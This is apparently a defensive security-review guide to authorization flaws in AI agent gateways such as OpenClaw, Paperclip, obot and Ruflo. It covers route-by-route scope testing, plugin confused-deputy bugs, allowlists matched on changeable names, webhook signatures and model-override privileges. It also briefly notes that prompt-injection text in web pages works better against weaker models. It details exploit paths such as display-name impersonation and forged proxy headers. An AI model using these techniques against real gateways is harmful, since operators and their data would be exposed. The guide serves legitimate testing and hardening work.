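OpenClaw's security policy treats the workspace memory file, `MEMORY.md`, as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit it has already crossed the operator's trust boundary. But a project downloaded from a stranger could include its own `MEMORY.md`, so the reviewer should find out who wrote the file.

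The reviewer tests each limit in the finished table. For the scoped operator, the reviewer tries to change the configuration with only write scope, through every route that reaches the gateway.

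## Checking that every network route enforces the same permissions

A route is one way for a request to reach an action. The same action may have several routes, such as a WebSocket method, an HTTP address, a chat command and a page that a plugin serves. Different code often handles each one, so a permission check on one route doesn't protect the others. A reviewer can find the gaps by comparing them:

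1. Choose an action and list every route that leads to it.
2. Note the scope that each route requires, reading the code as well as the documentation.
3. Send the request through each route as a caller who lacks the required scope. Every route should refuse it.
4. Send it again as a caller who holds that scope and no other. Every route should accept it.

The fourth step is needed because a refusal doesn't prove that the route checks scopes. The first caller's request may have failed because the token was mistyped or because the operator never enabled the route. The step also catches a fix that locks out people entitled to use the route.

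The list needs a separate entry for each case that changes a method's requirements, since the required scope can depend on what the request contains. OpenClaw's documentation gives several examples. Deleting an archived session needs only `operator.write`, while deleting any other session needs `operator.admin`. The method that relays commands to a paired device needs `operator.write` for ordinary commands and `operator.admin` for listing the device's folders. Some methods also apply a second check. For instance, a caller with `operator.pairing` can approve a new operator device but can't give it a scope the caller doesn't hold.

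### The model list

OpenClaw clients can request a list of models from the gateway by calling `models.list` over WebSocket or fetching `/v1/models`, one of the gateway's OpenAI-compatible endpoints, over HTTP. CIRCL's *OpenClaw has a Gateway HTTP /v1/models Route Bypasses Operator Read Scope* (2026) reproduces the advisory for CVE-2026-35619 (GHSA-68f8-9mhj-h2mp). The advisory compares the two routes using a caller with only `operator.approvals`, the scope for deciding on command approvals. Over WebSocket, the gateway accepted the connection but refused `models.list` with a missing-scope error for `operator.read`. It then returned the model data to the same caller over HTTP.

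The gateway checks scopes for WebSocket requests in one central place before passing the requests to their handlers. The HTTP route for the model list checked only the bearer token before returning the data. It never checked for the scope that the developers had already decided the list needed.

The harm was small because the caller could only read some information about models. OSV's *Authorization Bypass via HTTP /v1/models Endpoint* (2026) scores the flaw at 5.3. The same test would find this omission on a route that deletes sessions or runs tools, where it would be far worse.

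The advisory suggests that the HTTP code check for read scope before returning either the full model list or the entry for a single model. The check would call `authorizeOperatorScopesForMethod`, the helper function that the WebSocket code already uses. Copying the rule into the HTTP code would also have closed the hole, but a developer who later changed one copy might forget the other. The advisory also suggests keeping two regression tests, run against each new version, to catch the flaw if it returns. One sends the HTTP request with only `operator.approvals` and checks that it is refused. The other uses `operator.read` and checks that both routes accept it.

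Those tests cover a single action. Sending requests from the same two callers to every HTTP route on the reviewer's list would also catch a new route that a developer added without a permission check.

Version 2026.3.24 contains the fix. OSV's record also lists a commit (a saved change to the code) as a fix, but according to the advisory, the flaw was still present in that commit. OSV's data shows that the entry came from the advisory's reference links, so an automated process probably mistook the link for a fix. Anyone who checks only for that commit could conclude that vulnerable code is safe. Checking the version number is more reliable than looking for the commit, and running the two tests is more reliable than either.

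### Choosing a caller who should fail

The test can mislead if the reviewer uses OpenClaw's shared gateway token. On HTTP routes that token carries full operator rights, so the request will succeed even on a repaired version. The reviewer needs a login method that identifies the caller to the gateway, usually a trusted proxy, which is a separate server that logs people in and passes their identity to the gateway in HTTP headers.

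According to OpenClaw's manual page for these routes, a caller with such a login can limit a request's scopes by sending an `x-openclaw-scopes` header. Without the header, the gateway uses its default scopes, which include `operator.admin`, so a tester who forgets it is testing as an administrator. The header can't restrict a caller who is free to omit it, so either the proxy has to add it or the operator has to assign the person a role that limits their scopes.

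A caller with write scope won't do for the negative test either, because that scope includes read access. `operator.approvals` works because it doesn't.

Chat commands also need checking on every route, because the March 2026 fix that protected the sender list did not cover every way a command can arrive. *OpenClaw* (2026), a GitLab advisory of 2 July, describes a client sending a message through the gateway in a conversation linked to an outside chat service. The gateway could treat a command in that message as though it had come from the chat service, which let the client run commands that require `operator.approvals` or `operator.admin` without holding those scopes. A reviewer should run each command test twice, once in a conversation started in the web interface and once in a conversation started in a chat app.

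### Permissions a caller declares for itself

When an OpenClaw client opens a WebSocket connection, its first message requests a list of scopes. This is safe as long as the gateway checks the list against what the operator has approved. Between February and May 2026, the developers fixed five cases where the gateway accepted scopes that nobody had approved.

| Repaired in | Login method | Client | Device identity |
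|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.25 | Shared token or password | Operator clients, with exceptions | Unpaired |
| 2026.3.12 | Shared token or password | Any except the web interface | None |
| 2026.3.22 | Trusted proxy | Web interface | None |
| 2026.3.31 | Trusted proxy | Any except the web interface | Not specified |
| 2026.5.18 | Trusted proxy | Web interface | New and unpaired |

The first two cases involved people who held the shared token or password. OSV's *OpenClaw unpaired device identity can bypass operator pairing and self-assign operator scopes* (2026) describes a client that presented a self-signed device identity and received administrator scope before anyone had approved the device. The developers made pairing compulsory for such clients. GCVE's *OpenClaw* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-22172, describes how a client could also present no device identity and still keep the scopes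 it asked for. Version 2026.3.12 clears those scopes for clients other than the Control UI, OpenClaw's web interface.

Neither fix covered logins through a trusted proxy. The first in a series of flaws involving those logins, GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99, affected the web interface. OSV's *OpenClaw's Trusted-proxy Control UI sessions retain privileged scopes without device identity* (2026) explains that the gateway deliberately lets trusted-proxy sessions connect without a paired device, but it also let them keep any scopes they declared. Version 2026.3.22 still lets these sessions connect but removes the scopes.

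That repair did not cover any other kind of client. Someone who logged in through the same proxy with a different program could still declare `operator.admin` and keep it. In OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), the record for GHSA-g374-mggx-p6xc, the maintainers call the earlier fix incomplete and rate the remaining flaw as high severity. They extended the repair in version 2026.3.31.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-53821, again affected the web interface. The March repair had covered sessions with no device identity, but a restricted user could present a new, unpaired identity instead. According to the advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, the gateway accepted the declared scopes before tying them to an approved device or to the proxy user's intended rights. It then stored them for that connection, so the user remained an administrator until the connection closed or the gateway checked it again. Version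 2026.5.18 fixed this. OSV's *Scope Elevation in trusted-proxy Control UI WebSocket* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.7.

In their February repair note, the developers exempted web-interface connections through a trusted proxy from the new pairing rule. In May, they repaired a flaw involving an unpaired device on that kind of connection. An exception written into a repair note is an obvious place to test next, even if the developers had good reasons for it.

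All five repairs concerned the same rule, but each covered only some of the connections the rule applied to. A reviewer can test the rule across all twelve combinations of two login methods, two kinds of client and three device states (none, unpaired, and paired with narrow rights). For each combination, the reviewer requests `operator.admin` and notes which scopes the gateway grants, as listed under `hello.auth.scopes` in its reply to the opening message. The reviewer should then try an administrator-only method, because it might still run even if the listed scopes are correct.

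OpenClaw's documentation now describes how the gateway should work out a caller's scopes:

- the scopes come from the device's approval, and a session without a device starts with an empty list;
- the gateway adds any scopes that the operator has granted to that person by name;
- the header can then reduce the result but can't add to it;
- a named role, if the operator uses roles, can reduce it further.

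These rules determine the expected result for most of the grid. Shared-token sessions in the web interface are an exception because the maintainers deliberately treat them as trusted operators.

In the May flaw, the gateway stored the scopes, so the tester should also revoke a permission while a connection is open and then repeat the request. According to the documentation, the gateway closes a person's connections as soon as an administrator changes their role. For gateways that couldn't yet be upgraded, the May advisory recommended a restart after any change to the proxy's authorization policy.

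### Internal components with full rights

A request can also gain permissions as it passes through the framework. OpenClaw plugins can serve their own HTTP routes. Some rely on the gateway to identify the caller (`auth: "gateway"`), while others identify the caller themselves (`auth: "plugin"`). A plugin may also need to call the gateway, for example to start another agent.

From version 2026.3.7 until the fix in 2026.3.11, the component that made these calls for plugins used a "synthetic" client, which existed only inside the program and always had administrator scopes. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), the record for GHSA-xw77-45gv-p728, explains that this let plugin routes trigger administrator-only actions. According to Mondoo, a security company that republishes advisories, someone without credentials could use such a route to delete sessions, read their contents or run an agent.

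The gateway still performed its scope check, but it checked the permissions of the synthetic client rather than those of the person who had sent the request, and the request passed. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

OSV's *Authorization Bypass in Plugin Subagent Routes via Synthetic Admin Scopes* (2026) scores the flaw at 9.2, the highest score among the OpenClaw flaws in this group. The score reflects a special condition for the attack, probably that the operator has installed a plugin with a suitable route. OpenClaw's maintainers treat plugins as trusted code, but they don't trust strangers who reach the gateway through them.

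The developers needed three more repairs. Mondoo's *Gateway Plugin HTTP auth* reports that routes relying on the gateway's login still received administrator scope up to version 2026.3.24, whatever the caller's own scopes were. Positive Technologies' *Unauthenticated plugin-auth HTTP routes receive operator runtime scopes* (2026) reports that routes where the plugin checks the caller still received write scope in 2026.3.28, before the plugin had identified the caller. The last repair, in April, was for requests that declared only read permission but gained write permission.

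The severity of the write-scope flaw depends on which plugins are installed. Its CVSS 3.1 score is 8.2 (high), but the maintainers rated it medium. They expected harm only where a plugin performs a privileged action before it finishes checking the caller. Operators can check whether any of their installed plugins do this.

These repairs reduced the rights that a plugin route starts with, but some routes still start with rights of their own. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, an ordinary plugin route that uses the gateway's login starts with `operator.write` if the request has no scope header, though a named role can then reduce this. On a gateway without named roles, a reviewer should check whether someone with read-only access can change anything through such a route.

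To find similar cases in another framework, the reviewer can search for code that creates its own client or list of scopes instead of taking them from the incoming request. Scheduled jobs, plugins and agents that start other agents are likely places to find it. In OpenClaw, the hidden agents that an agent starts through `sessions_spawn` now act with the rights of the person who began the work.

### The same mistakes in other frameworks

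Paperclip is an open-source program for running "companies" made up of AI agents. One installation can host several companies, and their data is supposed to stay separate. In August 2026, Sagi Layani of the security firm Oasis Security published three flaws in Paperclip. The worst, CVE-2026-41679, has a severity score of 10.

In *Breaking the Paperclip*, Layani traces this flaw to two routes that both create a company but require different permissions. Only an administrator of the whole installation could create a company directly, but anyone with a "board-level" credential, a lower requirement, could import one from a file. The imported file can define agents and the commands they run, so anyone who could import a company and start one of its agents could run commands on the server with the rights of Paperclip's own account.

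Strangers could obtain the credential without anyone's help because Paperclip by default let people register without confirming an email address, and a new user could approve their own request for a lasting access key. A test that sent no credentials would have missed the problem, since the request would have been refused. When a system has open registration, the test should check that requests are refused when they come from the weakest account a stranger can create.

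Paperclip's fix, in version 2026.416.0, applies one shared check to the import and its preview. Only an administrator of the installation can now import a new company, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company. Anyone can still register, so strangers could still use any other route that accepts any registered account.

GCVE (2026) lists the flaw as exploited, with confirmation dated 17 August, although a fix had been available since April. It gives 2026.410.0 as the first unaffected version of Paperclip's server package, while Layani gives 2026.416.0, so it is safer to require at least 2026.416.0.

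Another Paperclip flaw, GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j, arose because each route had to reject unauthenticated requests itself. Paperclip labelled the sender of such a request "no actor" and passed the request to the route, and several routes didn't reject it. One returned the issues connected with an agent's run to anyone who knew the run's identifier, even if the run belonged to another company. Others revealed the software version and the instructions that agents use to work with Paperclip. Reading the code for routes that lacked the check would have found these flaws faster than testing the routes one at a time.

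Identifiers caused a more serious failure in obot, an open-source platform for connecting to MCP servers. An administrator can restrict a server to certain users, for example by letting only human resources staff use a server connected to personnel records. Users connect to a server by putting the server's identifier in the web address. OffSeq's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key in obot-platform obot* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-101084, reports that before version 0.21.1 any logged-in user who knew a restricted server's identifier could connect to it.

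The identifier a caller chose also determined whose data they reached, because obot connects to the outside service with stored credentials. A user with no account in the personnel system could read and change its records using the access the administrator had given obot.

obot did have a correct check. Corgea's *Obot has an authorization bypass in /mcp-connect/{id}* explains that the login process worked out properly whether the user had access, but a second check, meant for the web interface, wrongly granted it. The interface also hid restricted servers from users who weren't allowed to use them, so an administrator who looked there would have thought the restriction was working. Where a framework has several checks, the reviewer needs to find out whether a request must pass all of them or only one.

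A tester can check for this kind of flaw with two ordinary accounts that each own an item. Each account requests the other's item by its identifier, through every route. Hard-to-guess identifiers give limited protection because they may appear in logs or shared links. OpenClaw's documentation sets a useful standard under which knowing a file's identifier gives no access to files from another conversation.

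The GHSA notice for obot, in GitLab's *Obot has an authorization bypass in /mcp-connect/{id}* (2026), is dated 13 May and lists the fixed version. The CVE record appeared more than four months later, on 27 September.

### Missing authentication and missing authorization

Users of obot had to log in, but the software then failed to limit what they could do. In Ruflo, which runs groups of agents for the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, the vulnerable route required no login. NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* describes the flaw, which affected the default Docker setup before version 3.16.3. An attacker could send tool calls to Ruflo's MCP bridge, including calls to a tool that runs terminal commands. With that tool, the attacker could take control of the bridge's container, read the keys for model providers and alter the stored patterns that Ruflo's agents learn from.

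The default setup also made the bridge reachable from other machines. SecurityWeek reports that both the bridge and the MongoDB database listened on all of the host's network interfaces. The flaw has a severity score of 10, and MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026) lists missing authentication for a critical function (CWE-306) among the weaknesses.

Ruflo's developers released a fix within 24 hours of the disclosure on 30 June, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026). The fix doesn't undo changes an attacker has already made to the agents' memory, so owners of exposed installations also need to inspect that memory, replace their provider keys and rebuild the containers.

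Ruflo and obot need different repairs. A login requirement would have kept strangers away from Ruflo's bridge, but it would not have protected obot, whose attackers already had accounts. To test for missing authentication, the reviewer sends the request with no credentials, and to test for missing authorization, the reviewer sends it from a valid account that lacks the necessary right. Every route on the list should get both tests, because passing one doesn't show that a route would pass the other.

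A route can also authenticate users and still accept forged proof of identity. OSV's *Identity Header Forgery via Trusted-Proxy Configuration* (2026) describes how, in OpenClaw before version 2026.5.18, a program on the gateway's own machine could forge the headers that a trusted proxy uses to identify people. The program could pass as an operator, and even a perfect scope check would then have given it the operator's rights. The same release fixed CVE-2026-53821, in which the gateway identified the user correctly but granted too many permissions. Both flaws affected trusted-proxy logins, but each needed its own fix.

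Paperclip's third flaw, GHSA-x8hx-rhr2-9rf7, also involved false proof of identity. In local mode, Paperclip treated every request that arrived through the machine's internal network address as coming from an administrator. But a web page can sometimes send such requests through the visitor's browser. In a DNS rebinding attack, a website's name resolves first to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's own machine. The browser treats both as the same site, so a script on the page can communicate with the local program. Paperclip now checks the host name in each request and rejects unfamiliar ones. Any framework that trusts local connections without a credential should be tested to confirm that it does the same.

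Some flaws involve both authentication and authorization. GCVE classifies the Paperclip import flaw as improper authentication, missing authorization and an insecure default. A reviewer should record these problems separately, because Paperclip fixed the import check but kept open registration as a feature.

Finally, some frameworks authenticate clients but leave authorization to the operator. PraisonAI, another agent framework, supports scopes much like OpenClaw's, but it grants all of them to every client that logs in unless the operator has written a scope policy. Its documentation presents this as suitable for a single operator. Without a policy, the caller who should fail will succeed on every route, so if several people share the gateway, the operator needs to write one before comparing the routes can test the code.

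## Checking that a chat sender is the person the allowlist means

People who write to an agent through a chat app don't present a gateway token or hold scopes, so the channel adapter's allowlist check relies on the few fields describing the sender that the chat service delivers with each message. The adapter has to confirm that the message came from the chat service, pick a field that identifies the sender, and compare it with the allowlist. Researchers have found flaws at each step and in the separate check on commands.

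Direct messages and group messages can have different allowlists. According to OpenClaw's *Telegram access control*, a group message has to pass two checks, one on the group and one on the sender. Since version 2026.2.25, approving someone's pairing code has admitted them to direct messages only, so a reviewer should test an unlisted account in both direct messages and groups.

### Fields that the sender can change

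Most chat services give each account a permanent identifier and let the user choose one or more names. Suwansathit and colleagues propose asking, for every field an allowlist uses, whether the platform assigns it permanently or the user can change it. The platform's documentation usually has the answer. The table covers channels that OpenClaw supports.

| Channel | Field to match | Field that can change |
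|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Numeric user ID | @username |
| Nextcloud Talk | `actor.id` | `actor.name`, the display name |
| Discord | User ID | Name or tag |
| Slack | User ID | Username or display name |
| Google Chat | `users/` followed by the user ID | Email address |
| Microsoft Teams | Directory object ID | Sign-in name or display name |
| Mattermost | User ID | @username |
| IRC | Nickname, user name and host together | Nickname alone |

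IRC is the weakest case. OpenClaw's documentation calls the combined form stable, but users choose two of its three parts themselves.

Checking a suitable field doesn't help if the comparison is too loose. A Matrix address contains a local name and the server that hosts the account. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's Matrix plugin could match the local name without checking the server, so an account with the same name on another server could pass. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* describes a worse case in the voice-call extension. The extension compared only the endings of phone numbers and accepted an empty caller ID, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools.

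### Nextcloud Talk display names

Nextcloud Talk is the chat service in Nextcloud, a collaboration suite that organisations can run on their own servers. OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) records that OpenClaw's optional plugin for it accepted a match on either the account ID or the display name. An attack would go as follows:

1. The operator puts `alice` on the allowlist, meaning the account with that ID.
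2. Another Nextcloud user changes their display name to "alice", which requires no special rights.
3. That user writes to the agent. The plugin looks for their account ID on the list and doesn't find it.
4. The plugin then looks for their display name, finds `alice`, and accepts the message.

The developers removed the display name from the matching function and from the three places that called it. They also removed "name" from the function's declared match types. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the TypeScript compiler now reports an error in any code that still expects a match by name, which makes the flaw harder to reintroduce by accident.

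The fix is in version 2026.2.6 of the plugin, which users install separately from OpenClaw, so the reviewer has to check the plugin's own version number. Fort's company, AISLE, found the flaw, but Fort's table pairs this advisory number with a different flaw, so OSV is the safer place to look it up.

### Telegram usernames

Telegram gives every account a permanent number. A username such as @alice is optional, and somebody else can claim it once its holder gives it up. Up to version 2026.2.13, OpenClaw's Telegram adapter checked the allowlist for the sender's number and, if it found no match, for the username. It ignored capitalization and treated the @ sign as optional.

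With this flaw, if a trusted contact gave up the username @alice and a stranger registered it, OpenClaw's allowlist would admit the stranger without any change to its settings. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) scores the flaw at 6.9, while the Nextcloud flaw scores 9.3. Both flaws let the wrong person instruct an agent, but their scores differ because of the ratings for potential harm.

The project's automated tests had required this behaviour. One test put a username on the allowlist, sent a group message from the account with that username, and expected OpenClaw to process the message once. When the developers removed username matching, they renamed the test and changed the expected count from one to zero. The Nextcloud plugin had also passed a test for matching by name. A passing test shows only that the code does what its developers intended, so a reviewer should read the tests in which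 a sender gains access and check which field the code matched against the allowlist.

Version 2026.2.14 accepts only numeric IDs. This change alone would have locked out everyone whom an operator had listed by username, so the developers added a conversion to the repair command `openclaw doctor --fix` in OpenClaw's *fix(doctor): resolve telegram allowFrom usernames*. The command searches the Telegram settings, including the lists for individual groups, topics and extra bot accounts, for entries that aren't numbers. For each entry, it uses the bot's token to look up the account with that username on Telegram, then replaces the username with the account's numeric ID.

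If the lookup fails or the operator has not configured a bot token, the command leaves the entry unchanged. The adapter ignores unconverted entries, so a failed conversion keeps a legitimate user out but doesn't let a stranger in.

A successful conversion can be riskier, because Telegram returns the account that has the username now, which may not be the one that had it when the operator wrote the list. If a stranger has already taken over the username, the conversion gives them access that lasts even after they change their username. The operator should confirm each new number with the person it is supposed to identify. The command prints at most five replacements for each list and only counts the rest, so to find them all reliably, the operator should compare the configuration file before and after the conversion.

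### The same mistake in other channels

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 of the February advisories with this cause. OpenClaw's developers later made Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams, Mattermost and IRC match stable identities by default, in a single change titled *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in (#24907)*. Operators who still want to match names have to turn on `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`.

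Some channels could still grant access based on names. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that the security engineer Philip Garabandic found five more flaws with an AI-driven tool that looked for patterns from earlier advisories. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* places them in the Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams integrations and traces them to what happens at startup.

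At startup, an integration could look up the names on its allowlist and store the matching account IDs. An attacker who took a listed name before a restart could get their own ID stored. Later checks correctly compared IDs but accepted the attacker because the stored ID was theirs. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), which covers Discord display names, lists 2026.5.7 as the fixed version and scores the flaw at 8.6.

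A shared matching function would not have prevented this if the list it received already contained the wrong ID, so the reviewer has to find out how each ID got onto the list. To test for the flaw, the reviewer lists a test account by name, gives that name to a second account, restarts the gateway and sends a message from the second account. Without the restart, a vulnerable integration might pass the test.

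An allowlist also has to identify the right group. VPNCentral reports that, by default, OpenClaw's Zalo integration matched groups by name, so messages from a different group with the same name could reach the agent.

### What a webhook signature proves

Many chat services deliver messages by sending an HTTP request to a webhook, which is an address on the gateway. Anyone who can reach that address can send a forged request with the owner's account ID in the sender field. Matching on permanent IDs does not protect against this.

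A signature lets the gateway check that a request came from the chat service. In a common scheme, HMAC-SHA256, the service and the gateway share a secret. The service uses the secret and the request's content to calculate a short code, which it sends with the request. The gateway repeats the calculation on the content it received and refuses the request if the codes differ.

A matching code proves that someone with the secret produced the content and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the sender is on the allowlist or make a display name trustworthy, because the service signs whatever name the user has chosen. An attacker who captures a signed request may be able to resend it, unless the signed content includes a time or a unique number that the gateway checks.

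Ten of the February advisories concern webhook checks that were missing or that OpenClaw skipped in some circumstances. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the adapter for Telnyx, a telephone service, lacked the check and that the Telegram adapter wrongly skipped it. The adapter for Twilio, another telephone service, had an option to skip the check for requests from the gateway's own machine.

Many operators put a proxy or a tunnel in front of the gateway. If it runs on the same machine, requests from the whole internet appear to come from that machine. The Twilio exception then applied to everyone and could remove the protection entirely, though OpenClaw's documentation had described the option only as "less secure". The developers deleted the exception. Fort lists a similar flaw in the integration for BlueBubbles, which connects to iMessage.

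Four requests are enough for a basic test of a webhook:

- a correctly signed request, which the gateway should accept;
- the same request with one character of the message changed, which it should refuse;
- a request without a signature, sent directly to the gateway, which it should refuse;
- a request without a signature, sent through the installation's public address, which it should also refuse.

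The last request would reveal an exception for local traffic. The reviewer should also search the configuration for any setting that turns verification off.

### Skipped checks and inherited owner rights

An adapter can identify a sender correctly and still act on a message before checking the allowlist. GitLab's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) describes two cases in OpenClaw before version 2026.3.1. Unauthorized senders could interrupt the agent with ordinary phrases that it treated as stop requests, and could get the output of the `/models` command. A stop request has to take effect while the agent is busy, so the developers may have handled it before the normal checks. The score of 5.3 reflects only a small loss of integrity, although repeatedly stopping the agent also makes it less available.

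OffSeq's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* reports a similar problem in OpenClaw before version 2026.5.6. When a Telegram user pressed a button or triggered another interactive callback, OpenClaw could mark them as authorized before it applied the list of people allowed to use commands. A reviewer should therefore test commands, stop phrases and button presses from the unlisted account as well as plain text, because each may go through different code.

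OpenClaw's `ownerAllowFrom` setting lists who may use owner-only commands, and the wildcard `*` allows everyone. According to OSV, CVE-2026-53854 let a sender on the web chat or an internal route inherit a wildcard set for another channel, and so use owner commands that the operator had meant to open only on that channel. Version 2026.4.25 fixed the flaw. The advisory recommends that operators who can't upgrade write explicit owner lists for each channel.

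Some inherited permissions are intentional but still deserve a check. If an installation has no command owner yet, the first contact whose pairing is approved gets that role, which includes the right to approve shell commands. An operator who approves a friend before pairing their own account could make the friend the owner without noticing. In Telegram groups, OpenClaw uses the direct-message allowlist if the operator hasn't written a separate one for group senders. A wildcard meant for direct messages would then presumably admit every member of a permitted group.

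### What readable names are worth

Developers understandably accepted names, because an operator usually knows a colleague's username but not their account number, and a list of names makes it easy to see who has access. According to a comment in the old Google Chat code, email entries remained supported "for usability". OpenClaw's sample configurations listed Discord users by name until the commit that changed the six channels, which replaced the names with numbers.

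Numeric IDs take more work. Telegram users can get their number from the bot's reply if they message it directly while pairing is on, or the operator can find it in the logs. Other Telegram bots also report the number, but OpenClaw warns that they are less private. Some users entered the wrong kind of number. OpenClaw's *docs(telegram): clarify group and sender allowlists (#42451)* added an explanation that group IDs, which are negative, belong in a different setting from user IDs.

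This work is mostly limited to setting up the list, whereas a name that can change is a risk as long as it stays on the list. A framework can keep much of the convenience of names by looking up a name once, asking the operator to confirm the account, and storing only the account's ID for the check. The operator can write the name in a comment beside the ID. An earlier version of OpenClaw's setup wizard accepted Telegram usernames and converted them to IDs, but setup now asks for numeric IDs only.

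Matching by name is easier to justify in a workplace where only an administrator can change names and nobody reuses the name of someone who has left. OpenClaw's security policy excludes reports based only on an operator having turned on a setting marked "dangerous". If `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` is on, the reviewer should record it as a risk of that installation and find out who can change the names on its list.

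## Checking what a caller may do by choosing the model

A correctly identified caller can still gain extra privileges through the contents of a request. Some request fields override part of the operator's configuration, such as the language model the agent uses or the address of the model's provider. If the gateway accepts such a field from anyone who may send a message, every sender can change a setting that belongs to the operator.

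### How OpenClaw reads a request in OpenAI's format

Developers have written many programs for OpenAI's HTTP interface to its models. A framework that accepts the same requests can work with those programs without new code on either side, which is the reason OpenClaw gives for supporting the format. Most installations of chat front ends such as Open WebUI and LibreChat expect a model list at `/v1/models`, and existing OpenAI chat clients can usually start with `/v1/chat/completions`. Many document-search systems expect `/v1/embeddings`, which turns text into lists of numbers that programs can compare. OpenClaw's version of the interface is off by default.

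The `model` field in a request to OpenClaw names an agent, whereas in a request to OpenAI it names a language model. For example, `openclaw/research` sends the message to the agent called "research", which answers with the model the operator has configured for it. To replace that model, the caller adds an `x-openclaw-model` header with a value such as `openai/gpt-5.4`. The agent keeps its tools and instructions. On the embeddings route, the same header selects the embedding model.

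### Why choosing a model is a privileged act

The advisory for CVE-2026-62186, the flaw in OpenClaw's model override, supports only the general claim that the override needed stronger authorization and could expose confidential data, and it gives no mechanism. The reasons below are inferences from how the framework works, with some support from other sources.

The model's provider receives the whole prompt, including context files and the results of tool calls. An operator may run a model on their own hardware because the agent handles personnel files, or use a particular company because they have a data contract with it. A caller who overrides that choice could send the same material to a company the operator didn't choose. Of the header's effects, this would best explain the high confidentiality rating.

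The override also determines which stored key is used for the call, so a caller could choose the most expensive model available and leave the operator with the bill. According to OpenClaw, a request fails with an authentication error if the gateway has no credential for the provider the caller names. Callers are therefore mostly limited to providers the operator has already set up, plus any local model server that needs no key.

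Models also differ in how well they resist manipulation, as Santra and colleagues' exploits showed. Someone who could switch an agent to a weaker model might make hostile text in a web page more likely to succeed, and the agent would still have all its tools. But the same exploits also worked on the stronger model after rewording, so switching models would mainly save an attacker effort.

On a gateway that keeps confidential work on a local model and also holds a key for a cloud service, a caller can use the header to send that work to the cloud, reversing the operator's main decision about privacy. On a gateway with one provider and several similar models, the override probably affects little except cost, and matters less than the ability to send messages and invoke tools, which `operator.write` already grants.

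OpenClaw's own rules also support treating the choice of model as privileged. OpenClaw requires `operator.admin` to change the configuration, which sets an agent's normal model. With the header, a caller without `operator.admin` could change the model for one request at a time.

### What the record of CVE-2026-62186 contains

Rex Liu reported the flaw, which became public on 30 June 2026 and received its CVE number on 13 July. The CVE Program's two-sentence entry, *OpenClaw < 2026.6.8 Authorization Bypass via HTTP Model Override* (2026), places the flaw in "OpenAI-compatible HTTP model overrides" and attributes it to "misconfigured input paths". It names no header, scope or function in the code. An advisory with the same title from VulnCheck, the company that assigned the number, repeats the two sentences without adding detail.

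The phrase about misconfiguration could mislead an operator into thinking a correctly configured gateway was safe. According to OpenClaw's manual, any caller of the interface could use the header, so an attacker didn't need the operator to make a mistake.

The entry does contain some facts that help with ranking, including CVSS scores of 7.2 under version 4.0 and 7.6 under version 3.1. On 14 July the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that found no known exploitation, an attack that is hard to automate and a partial technical impact.

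The commit that OSV lists as the fix is the one from which the developers built release 2026.6.8, so it also covers dozens of unrelated changes. OSV's list of affected versions skips from the April releases to 2026.6.8-beta.2, omitting every release from May, although the stated range covers everything before 2026.6.8. A scanner that checks only the list would therefore not flag an installation of 2026.5.7. The list does include beta.2, which is probably not affected because the developers had already made the change in beta.1. Beta.2 falls within the range only because version numbers sort a beta before its final release.

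According to the developers' summary, which is more informative than the register, version 2026.6.8 requires administrator privileges for session and model overrides sent over HTTP. The manual contains the remaining details, and comparing two editions of it is the easiest way to see what changed.

In its documentation for version 2026.5.7, OpenClaw says that `x-openclaw-model` overrides the selected agent's model, without stating any conditions. In the 2026.6.9 documentation, it calls this "an owner-level override". OpenClaw now lets anyone with the shared token or password use it, but callers who log in under their own identity need `operator.admin`. A caller with only write scope gets a 403 error with a message naming the missing scope.

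Before the repair, the code matched the manual, so a reviewer checking one against the other would have passed it. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to ask what a caller could do with the header and which scope OpenClaw required for the same result elsewhere.

### Which callers the repair affects

The effect of the missing check depended on how the caller had logged in. The table applies when the operator has turned on the interface and hasn't given anyone a named role that limits their scopes further.

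| Caller | Scopes the gateway applies | Override before 2026.6.8 | Override since 2026.6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the shared token or password | All operator scopes, even if the request asks for fewer | Accepted | Accepted |
| Trusted-proxy user whose scope header contains only `operator.write` | `operator.write`, which includes reading | Accepted | Refused with error 403 |
| Trusted-proxy user without a scope header | The default set, including `operator.admin` | Accepted | Accepted |

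Only the user with narrowed scopes gets a different result. The "accepted" in that row is an inference from both the CVE description and the older manual, since neither gives a worked example.

The missing header check in the shared-token row is intentional. Anyone with that token can already change the configuration, so the check would not restrict them. OpenClaw's maintainers made the same exception for the flaw that let a chat message run administrator commands. GitLab's notice for that flaw exempts HTTP requests made with a shared secret.

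An installation was therefore exposed only if its operator had enabled the interface, used a login method that supports restricted permissions, and restricted at least one caller's permissions. Probably only a small share of OpenClaw gateways meet all three conditions. The share may be larger among gateways that several people use, where these restrictions matter most.

The fix also depends on who sets the scope header, since a caller who can leave it out keeps the default scopes. OpenClaw can run without any login on a private network (`gateway.auth.mode="none"`), where the new check stops only callers who choose to send a header limiting their own scopes. A trusted proxy should also overwrite any scope header the user sends, because the user could otherwise request administrator rights.

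To test the repair, a reviewer sends three requests through the proxy:

1. A message from a caller limited to `operator.write`, without the override. The gateway should answer it.
2. The same message with `x-openclaw-model` added. The gateway should refuse it and name `operator.admin` as the missing scope.
3. The same message and override from a caller with `operator.admin`. The gateway should answer it with the chosen model.

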